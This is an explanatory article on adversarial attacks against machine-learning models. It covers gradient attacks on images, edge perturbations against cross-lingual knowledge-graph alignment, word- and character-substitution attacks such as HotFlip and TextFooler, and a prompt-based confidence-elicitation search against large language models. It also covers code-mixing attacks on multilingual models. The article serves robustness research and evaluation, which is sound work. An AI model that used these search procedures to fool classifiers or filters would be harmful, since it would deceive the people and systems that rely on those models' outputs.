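# Adversarial attacks on cross-lingual and graph-structured language tasks

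## What an adversarial perturbation is for an image, a sentence and a graph

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by altering its data. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is usually small, and the attacker can apply it to an input or to the training examples. Researchers were describing attacks on spam filters by 2004, and from 2013 a large body of work grew up around image classifiers, which assign a label such as "panda" to a picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes what is still the standard example, in which a classifier labels a picture of a panda correctly but mislabels a copy that a person can't distinguish from the original. Models that process text, or facts stored as a graph, also fail under chosen changes, but a small change is harder to define for a sentence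 or a graph than for a picture.

### The image case

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, a classifier with parameters $\theta$ has a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the right label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting $\theta$. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adjusting $x$, within a perturbation budget, the limit on how much may change. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

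$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of perturbations that the budget allows. For images $\mathcal{S}$ is often a box: no pixel may move by more than some amount $\varepsilon$. Without a budget the problem is trivial, since the attacker could swap the panda for a picture of a bus, and then the answer "bus" would not be a mistake.

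The first such result for deep networks, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), took the opposite approach. They fixed a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest change that produced it, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Using a general-purpose optimiser, they found an approximate solution for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Their comparison with random noise on handwritten digits shows that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still got the right label, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

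Running an optimiser for each image is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single gradient computation. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. If the loss were exactly linear near $x$, each pixel would make its own separate contribution, and the best use of the budget would be to move every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative:

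$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. With $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image encoding, it changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's label for a picture. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, which people can still read easily, one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the success of such a crude method as a clue to why the weakness exists, but their explanation is one of several competing ones.

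The loss of a real network is not linear, so one large step can miss much of the available damage. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with a budget of 0.03, a step size of 0.02 and a gradient that stays positive, the first step brings it to 0.52. The second would bring it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53.

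The loss has many separate peaks, so PGD might not find anything near the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points inside the box around each of five images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, but conceded that their search might have missed an isolated higher peak.

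### Words and edges

Both formulas require inputs that can change by small amounts, but words are discrete. A neural text model replaces each word or piece of a word with an embedding, a vector learned in training, and the gradient exists only with respect to that vector. A small step away from the vector for "good" ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The nearest word may still be "good", or it may lie in a very different direction from the gradient. The attacker therefore has to search among replacements for whole words or word pieces.

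Graphs raise the same difficulty. A graph is usually represented by its adjacency matrix $A$, in which an entry is 1 if two nodes are linked and 0 if they are not. A gradient step of 0.02 would change a 0 to 0.02, which is not a valid entry. In *Adversarial Attack against Cross-lingual Knowledge Graph Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) keep the gradient and projection of PGD but redefine the budget set so that each possible link either changes completely or stays the same.

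A small change also has to be defined differently for text than for images. Deleting "not" from a film review is a tiny edit, but it may reverse the correct answer, in which case a model that changes its answer is right to do so. Attacks on text therefore aim to preserve meaning. Zhang and colleagues use two existing attacks of this kind for comparison. One swaps words based on their sememes, the minimal units of meaning, and the other changes only inflections, such as "runs" to "ran". People have to judge whether an edited sentence still means the same thing, whereas pixel distance can be calculated, although it only roughly measures what a person would notice.

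For graphs, the budget is normally a count. Zhang and colleagues write it as $|\hat{A} - A| \le \Delta$, where $\hat{A}$ is the altered matrix and $\Delta$ is the number of links that may change. Their main experiments alter 5% of the links. Even when the total is low, the changes can be concentrated on particular nodes. They also set a budget for each attacked node, and recommend two or three changes because their graphs contain between 2.3 and 2.9 links per node. Those averages match the number of links divided by the number of nodes, but each link has two ends, so an average node has about five links. An attack within the recommended budget can therefore change roughly half of a node's links while changing only a small share of the graph's.

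### What the attacker can alter and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model. For example, a spammer might pad a message with harmless words to get it past a filter. A poisoning attack changes the data used to train or retrain a model, as when the spammer plants mislabelled messages in the training data for the filter's next version. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the reference taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, treats the two separately.

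Evasion and poisoning are harder to tell apart for graphs, because many graph models use the same whole graph for training and prediction. Deleting a link is evasion unless someone then retrains the model on the altered graph, which makes it poisoning. If the description of an experiment doesn't say whether the model was retrained, readers can't tell which kind of threat was measured.

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access to data. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, as all the formulas above require. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients, and may only be able to submit inputs and observe outputs. The attacker can instead train a surrogate model, perhaps with a similar design and similar data, compute a perturbation on it, and use that perturbation against the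 real target.

Withholding gradients from the attacker protects some models more than others. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on images that PGD had already perturbed, a defence known as adversarial training, and tested them against white-box and black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, their network kept an accuracy of 46% against the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against black-box attacks that used other models. On handwritten digits, the figures were 89% and 95%. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless we also know what the attacker had access to.

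### Knowledge graphs in two languages

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Redwood_City, located in, San_Mateo_County). Search engines and question-answering systems use these graphs. People build them separately in different languages, so the same town can appear in two graphs under different names and with different facts. Entity alignment is the task of finding which entities in two graphs refer to the same thing.

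*Adaptive Graph Convolutional Network for Knowledge Graph Entity Alignment* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the task with part of California in French and English. Cut down to six entities, the example has Ville_de_séquoia, Le_Parc_Menlo and Comté_de_San_Mateo in the French graph, and Redwood_City, Menlo_Park and San_Mateo_County in the English graph. Suppose that each graph holds two triples, which place the two towns in the county, and that someone has already matched Ville_de_séquoia with Redwood_City. An alignment model trains on known matches like this one, called seed pairs, and has to find the other two matches itself.

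Current methods represent each entity as a vector, called an embedding. *A Benchmarking Study of Embedding-based Entity Alignment for Knowledge Graphs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 23 of these methods. One family builds on TransE, which treats a relation as a movement from head to tail. TransE learns vectors for which $\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r}$ lies close to $\mathbf{t}$, and uses the distance $\|\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t}\|$ to measure how implausible the triple is.

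Another family uses a graph convolutional network (GCN), which computes each node's embedding from those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the standard rule for one layer:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers for each node. $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra link from every node to itself, so multiplying by it adds up the rows of each node and its neighbours. The two factors of $\tilde{D}$, which contains the number of links of each node, scale these sums so that nodes with many links do not dominate. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. After two layers, a node's embedding depends on everything up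 to two links away.

To align two graphs, training moves the embeddings of each seed pair closer together. The embeddings of other matching entities also tend to move closer, because those entities have matching neighbours. The program then matches each remaining entity to the one in the other graph with the nearest embedding.

A simplified version of the six-entity example shows why this works and where an attacker can interfere. Each entity has a single number instead of a long vector. The two members of the seed pair start at 1 and all other entities start at 0. There are no learned weights, and each of two layers replaces a node's value with the plain average of that value and its neighbours' values. Both graphs have the same shape, so both produce the same values. The attacker then deletes one French triple, the one that places Ville_de_séquoia in the county, and we recompute the French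 values.

| Entities | English value | French value | French value after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood_City / Ville_de_séquoia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| San_Mateo_County / Comté_de_San_Mateo | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Menlo_Park / Le_Parc_Menlo | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Before the deletion, every entity has the same value as its counterpart. Afterwards, the French county has the value 0, the closest English value is 0.17, and the procedure matches the county with Menlo_Park. The deletion changes no names and nothing in the English graph. Menlo_Park is now the nearest neighbour of two French entities. In high-dimensional spaces, a few points often become the nearest neighbour of many others. This tendency, called hubness, makes alignment harder even without an attacker.

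The toy example exaggerates the effect of an attack. Its one deletion removed half of the French graph, far more than any small budget would allow, and real entities have more neighbours and often informative names. Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both ran their tests on DBP15K, a dataset that pairs English with Chinese, Japanese and French graphs of tens of thousands of triples or more. Each pair of graphs has 15,000 known matches, and experiments commonly use 30% of them as seed pairs and the rest for testing.

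### Scoring an alignment

For each test entity the model ranks the candidates in the other graph, which in *An Industry Evaluation of Embedding-based Entity Alignment* (2020) means every entity that graph contains. Two scores summarise where the correct matches landed. Hits@1 is the share of test items for which the correct answer is ranked first. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer, or, as *SE-GNN* (2025) writes it for a test set $S_t$,

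$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{e \in S_t} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_e}$$

Suppose that the correct answers to four test items come out at ranks 1, 1, 2 and 10.

| Test item | Rank | Adds to Hits@1 | Adds to MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.65 |

An item ranked first adds 1 to both the Hits@1 and MRR columns. Any other item adds nothing to Hits@1 and more than 0 but at most 0.5 to MRR. MRR therefore can never be lower than Hits@1, and the two are equal only when every item ranks first. MRR also cannot exceed the midpoint between Hits@1 and 1.

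MRR cannot be lower than Hits@1, which gives a quick check on published results. Zhang and colleagues report a Hits@1 of 0.919 and an MRR of 0.91 for one alignment model on the unperturbed French and English graphs. By their own definitions, at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

The two scores also respond differently to an attack. If an attacker pushes item B from first place to second, Hits@1 halves to 0.25, while MRR falls only to about 0.53. If B falls to rank 1,000, Hits@1 is again 0.25, but MRR falls to 0.40. Hits@1 measures how many matches the attacker broke, and MRR also partly reflects how far the correct matches fell in the ranking. Scores should be compared only between tests that use the same share of seed pairs. *Knowing When to Trust Images* (2026), which still uses these metrics, reports results with 20%, 50% and 80% of the known matches as seeds, and most methods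 improve as the share grows.

### What "transfer" can mean

Papers on these attacks use the word "transfer" for several findings that support quite different conclusions.

Method transfer means reusing an attack procedure from one domain in another. Zhang and colleagues do this when they run PGD, which was designed for pixels, on adjacency matrices. The attack's success shows that the alignment model has usable gradients and that someone found a sensible budget for changing links, but it doesn't show that image classifiers and alignment models are weak for the same reason.

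A perturbation transfers when it succeeds, unchanged, against a model, language or modality for which it was not computed. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on images of handwritten digits. Images perturbed to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units in 20.3% of cases. Images perturbed to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one in 6.6% of cases. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either set of perturbations, caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors in at most 5% of cases, so the size of the perturbations alone does not explain the transfer. A surrogate model is useful to an attacker only to the extent that perturbations computed on it transfer to the target.

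Models in different domains each fail under perturbations made for them. The gradient sign method makes digit classifiers misclassify images. On the Chinese and English graphs of Zhang and colleagues, changing 5% of the links, chosen with an alignment model's own gradients, lowered that model's Hits@1 from 0.796 to 0.497. These failures could come from one shared defect or from two unrelated ones.

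Of these findings, perturbation transfer gives the most direct evidence on whether two models share a weakness, because the same change has to work on both. It is also the hardest to test across domains. Two image classifiers accept the same pixels, and a multilingual model accepts sentences in several languages, but a picture and a bare graph of triples have no common input format, so a pattern of pixel values can't be added to an adjacency matrix.

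## Attacks on text by word and character substitution

An attacker cannot try every combination of word replacements in a sentence. If each word of a 20-word film review has 50 synonyms, the review has more than $10^{34}$ altered versions. Practical evasion attacks therefore score single changes using little computation, make the best one and repeat.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use the gradient even though text does not allow small steps. They represent each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, where the entry for the current symbol is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the slope of the loss $L$ for each entry, so the estimated effect of the swap at position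 $i$ is

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is the entry for symbol $b$ at that position. If the slope is 0.9 for the new symbol and 0.1 for the current one, the loss should rise by about 0.8. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single swaps. Testing them one by one would take 13,800 runs of the model, but one forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all of them.

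The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly from one symbol to the other, which it may not. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each swap. The best first swap also may not belong to the best set of swaps, so the method uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step and drops the weakest.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character and assigns one of four topics. They changed at most 10% of the characters and allowed a swap only if it produced a non-word, because turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label.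 Crowd workers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.5% on clean stories to 85.7% on altered ones.

The formula also works for whole words. *OutFlip* (2021) describes a word-level version of HotFlip that picks the swap with the largest estimated rise in loss, provided that the two words are similar enough and are the same part of speech. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied strict conditions of this kind to film reviews, they produced adversarial versions of only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

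### Searching by query

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed an attack called TextFooler for a black-box attacker who can submit texts and read off the predicted label and the model's confidence in it. The attacker first deletes each word in turn and measures its importance,

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

where $F_Y(X)$ is the confidence in the correct label $Y$ for the full sentence and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the sentence without word $w$. If the deletion alone changes the label, the score also includes the gain in confidence for the new label. The attacker then works through the words from the most to the least important, skipping function words such as "the".

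For each word, TextFooler collects up to 50 near neighbours from a set of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, converts the old and new sentences to vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards the candidate if the vectors are too far apart. If any surviving candidate changes the target model's label, TextFooler uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the original label and moves on to the next word.

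In this example, which uses invented scores, a classifier labels the sentence "A warm, funny film with a clever script" positive with a confidence of 0.94. Deleting "clever" lowers the confidence to 0.71, deleting "funny" lowers it to 0.79, and no other deletion lowers it below 0.88. The search therefore starts with "clever" and continues with "funny". The minimum sentence similarity is 0.85.

| Word | Candidate | Sentence similarity | Positive confidence | Outcome |
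|---|---|---|---|---|
| clever | cleverly | not computed | not queried | Rejected: an adverb |
| clever | cunning | 0.78 | not queried | Rejected: too dissimilar |
| clever | smart | 0.97 | 0.90 | Label unchanged |
| clever | shrewd | 0.93 | 0.66 | Label unchanged, kept for the lowest confidence |
| funny | amusing | 0.92 | 0.58 | Label unchanged |
| funny | comical | 0.90 | 0.44 | Label changes, chosen |
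| funny | laughable | 0.87 | 0.12 | Label changes, but less similar |

The result is "A warm, comical film with a shrewd script", which the classifier labels negative. The attacker has sent 14 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and five for the candidates. If "comical" had not been on the list, the search would have ended with "laughable", and a person might well read that review as negative too. The similarity filters are supposed to reject substitutions that change the meaning, but they compare vectors that only approximate it.

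The published description of the filter is also inconsistent. In the text of their paper, Jin and colleagues compare each new version with the original sentence, but in their pseudocode they compare it with the already altered sentence. Under the second rule, every change could pass the filter and the final sentence could still be very different from the original.

### The early results

Some of the first evidence came from an attack that adds text instead of replacing it. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) added a distracting sentence to a Wikipedia paragraph before a model answered a question about it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that the sentence resembles the question but does not contradict the correct answer. Across sixteen models, adding grammatical sentences of this kind cut the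 average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, from 75% to 36%. The best system of the time scored 84.7% on ordinary paragraphs, compared with 91.2% for humans. The correct answer stays in the paragraph, so these results do not depend on whether two words are really synonyms.

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested translation systems that process text character by character. They introduced errors into every word of a sentence, using either natural misspellings or artificial errors, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, and found the systems far too sensitive to both. They did not search for harmful errors, and they changed far more of the text than most attacks are allowed to. A follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in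 Machine Translation* (2019), added artificial errors to the training data and natural ones to the test data, and the training helped most where misspellings were frequent. Such training does much less against an attacker who searches for harmful errors. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on random character changes, HotFlip's success rate fell only from 98.2% to 95.6%. Training on HotFlip's swaps lowered it to 69.3%.

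TextFooler's results became the best known of this period because the attack targeted BERT, Google's pre-trained language model, which then led most text benchmarks. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 examples from each dataset. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews, with 16.7% of the words changed, and from 90.9% to 13.6% on the much longer IMDB reviews, with 6.1% changed. On SNLI, a dataset where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0%.

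Most of the drop in accuracy comes from how the attack chooses which words to replace. Jin and colleagues repeated the attack with those words picked at random, keeping the number of changes and the method for choosing synonyms the same. BERT's accuracy on the short reviews was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

The altered texts were much less effective against other models. BERT's accuracy was 90.2%, almost its normal score, on IMDB reviews that had fooled a simple convolutional network. The attacks transferred better on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy was 67.7% on sentences that had fooled a model called InferSent.

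### The dispute over meaning

These success rates assume that the original label is still correct for the altered text. Jin and colleagues checked this with two human judges per task, using 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered SNLI sentences. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI sentences. Their error analysis explains part of the disagreement. If a caption mentions a running kid, it follows that "a kid is running" but not that "a girl is running". A model that changes its answer after that swap is right, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

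Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that people call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ. They therefore asked judges a stricter question, whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's sentences averaged 3.28 and those of an older attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below 4, the level for "agree". One successful TextFooler attack changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

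Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters until human judges agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentence vectors, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table gives the attack's success rate against BERT and the human ratings where they collected them.

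| Dataset | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The word-similarity threshold caused most of the drop in attack success. Without it, success on IMDB went back up to 87.1%, even with the other two filters in place. In a review of 215 words, one bad substitution probably changes the vector for the whole text very little, so it passes the sentence filter. A stronger search did not recover the lost successes. On the short film reviews, under the strict filters, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded in 12.0% of cases with more than 4,400 queries per text, while TextFooler's succeeded in 10.6%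 with 27.

So most of the reported success depended on substitutions that people would not accept as equivalent. Some of those substitutions may still have exposed real errors, because a substitution can change a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label. When TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", BERT labelled the remark negative, though the new phrase is odd rather than critical. The strict filters reject cases like this, so the success rate under them probably understates the share of real errors, while the rate under the original filters overstates it. Some successes would pass any reasonable filter. For example, BERT changed its classification of "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films".

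Whether a sentence also has to look natural depends on who will read it. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) surveyed 378 people on more than 3,000 texts, some original and some produced by nine attacks. The participants identified 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered. Being noticed matters for a fake product review, which has to persuade its readers, but less for illegally shared documents, an example from Morris and colleagues, because the readers want the content and don't care that someone has altered it.

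The dispute also arises when the substitutes come from another language, or when an attack designed for sentences serves as a baseline on a knowledge graph.

### Language models under typos and paraphrases

Recent work on large language models mostly measures the effect of ordinary errors and does not search for the worst one. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, altered 10% of the words in four sets of questions on reading comprehension, everyday physical knowledge, continuing short passages and school mathematics. They either replaced one letter in a word with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four sets.

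| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.905 | 0.758 | 0.818 |
| GPT-4o | 0.878 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.869 | 0.732 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 0.550 | 0.539 |

Extended reasoning did not help GPT-5.4, and under keyboard errors it coincided with a larger loss. However, the GPT scores are based on only 100 questions per set, so the gap of almost six points between the two modes amounts to about 23 questions out of 400. The smaller models answered 1,000 questions per set, in three repetitions.

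Adding fillers such as "um" had almost no effect, so longer prompts do not explain the losses. Zhu and colleagues attribute them to tokenisation, the step that cuts text into the word pieces for which a model has embeddings. A misspelled word breaks into unusual pieces, from which the model has to infer the intended word. But splitting alone is not enough to cause losses, because errors that imitate faulty text scanning split words even more, yet barely affected a model with 70 billion parameters, perhaps because those pieces had appeared in its training data.

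Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.698 to 0.420 on the mathematics problems when letters were out of order, the largest drop of any open model on any of the four sets. Across the four open models, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when the error hit a number, compared with 33% when it did not. But an error in a number can change the meaning of the problem. Swapping two characters in "48" gives "84", and a model that solves the new problem correctly will be marked wrong. Part of the measured loss is therefore due to missing information and is weak evidence about robustness. The 33% is better evidence of a real weakness, since a person can usually recover a misspelled word.

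Correcting the text first does not reliably restore accuracy. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost to keyboard errors in reading comprehension, but it lowered accuracy further for swapped letters because it often chose the wrong dictionary word. When the model repaired the text itself, its reading-comprehension accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.13 because it rewrote the passage that contained the answer.

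In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks, and checked samples with a language-model judge and, for the riskiest changes, three human experts. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it. They report each model's loss from the most harmful change of each type. Typos, spacing errors and other changes to words lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered scores by 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for GPT-5 and at most 1.2 for each of the six open-weight models. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and other language models may process such text more easily than the varied wording of real users.

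Romanou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy improved, but the average loss from the most harmful word-level changes shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested how reliably a language model grades student answers after they have been altered. Synonym substitution reduced the reliability of the grades more than typos or scanning errors did. However, some synonyms changed the meaning of an answer or broke its grammar, so the lower grades for those answers may have been fair.

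### How much scale has helped

Larger models lose slightly less to altered words. Romanou and colleagues measured a loss of 9.4 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 7.1 for the version with 70 billion, and losses of 9.3 and 7.5 for Qwen models with 4 and 32 billion. Scale made more difference with stray characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks and line breaks. The smaller Llama model lost 21.6 points to these, the larger one lost 10.5, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9. Zhu and colleagues found that swapped letters left reading comprehension scores steady at 70 billion parameters but still lowered mathematics scores by 13 points.

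Size is also a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on recognising what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean requests, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as that of Qwen2.5-7B, its successor of the same size. Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.3 points, while the other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26. These results come from one random set of typos on 500 requests, so the exact ranking could change. *LANTERN* (2026) also found no clear link between size and robustness among small open models. Some of its scores rose after the text was disturbed, which suggests that differences of a few points can be noise.

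All of these losses are much smaller than TextFooler's reduction of BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but the comparison makes the newer models look more robust than they are. Their losses came from random errors, and an attacker who searched for damaging errors could do at least as much harm. TextFooler itself was far weaker when it chose words at random.

Searching is harder against a commercial model that returns text without confidence scores, because TextFooler's loop needs those scores to decide which substitution to keep. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, get around this by prompting the model to state its confidence. They ask for several guesses at the label and a rating for each, from "Lowest" to "Highest", and convert the ratings to points from 1 to 5. Each guess also counts for one point. If $\alpha_c$ is the total for label $c$, including a small starting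 value, the estimated confidence is

$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

For example, if the totals are 15 for "positive" and 5 for "negative", the estimate for "positive" is 0.75. The attacker replaces up to five words with synonyms, one at a time, and keeps each substitution that lowers the estimate for the current label.

Formento and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, with tasks in sentiment, news topics and yes-or-no questions. They report that it succeeded more often and with fewer queries than the best earlier attack that relied on labels alone. The search therefore works on models many times the size of BERT. It takes its synonyms from the same embeddings as TextFooler and its similarity scores from the same sentence encoder, which Morris and colleagues found too lenient at its usual settings.

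## Attacks that use or cross several languages

A multilingual model gives an attacker many more substitutes for each word, because most words have a translation in every language the model covers. Such a model first learns from text in many languages, sometimes 100 or more. Developers then often train it for a particular task on English examples alone, and it can still do the task in other languages, though somewhat less accurately. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer.

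An attacker can mix several languages within one input, substituting translations where TextFooler substituted synonyms, or can compute a perturbation while the model works in one language and reuse it unchanged while the model works in another. Only the second attack counts as perturbation transfer. A model that fails on mixed sentences may simply be poor at reading mixed text or one of the languages.

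### Building the worst mixture

Many multilingual people use words or phrases from several languages in one sentence, which is called code-mixing. The sentence usually follows the grammar of one language and borrows words from another. *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) presents two black-box attacks that imitate code-mixing by starting from an English sentence and borrowing from other languages.

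The word-level attack, PolyGloss, takes its candidates from bilingual dictionaries. A dictionary may give a translation for the wrong sense of a word, such as the French for a riverbank when the sentence is about a financial bank. PolyGloss therefore translates the whole sentence too and keeps a candidate only if it appears in that translation.

The phrase-level attack, Bumblebee, needs no dictionary. It runs a word aligner, a program that estimates which words in a sentence and its translation correspond, and takes the matching phrases as candidate replacements. It rejects a replacement that would extend a run of words in one language but break the phrase's word order.

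Both attacks then search from left to right. At each position, the attacker tries the candidates from every language and keeps the version that gives the model the highest loss. The search requires the model's confidence in the correct label, but not its gradients. A 20-word sentence with one candidate per word in each of 14 languages has more than $10^{23}$ possible mixtures, of which this search tests about 280.

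In one successful attack, the model had to decide whether "We didn't know where they were going" implies a second sentence about where "the people were traveling to". Bumblebee replaced the end of the second sentence with "les gens allaient", French for "the people were going". The model changed its answer from "entailment" to "neutral", although the meaning had hardly changed.

A larger supply of candidate phrases helps the attacker more than a more thorough search. When Bumblebee borrowed phrases only from Swahili, keeping three partly altered sentences at each step instead of one raised its success rate from 48.5% to 49.7%. Adding French and Spanish raised it to 75.7%.

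### Worst mixtures and random mixtures

Tan and Joty tested the attacks on XNLI, a set of 5,010 sentence pairs in 15 languages, where models must classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They attacked two sizes of XLM-R, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and Unicoder, all trained for the task in English. As a control, they also picked replacement phrases at random from the candidates instead of searching for harmful ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the phrase-level attack and splits each loss into the part that random mixing causes and the part that the search adds.

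| Model | Unmixed | Random mixture | Worst mixture found | Loss from random mixing | Further loss from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 | 4.81 | 66.86 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 | 8.87 | 61.66 |
| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 | 6.49 | 54.72 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 | 8.14 | 61.94 |

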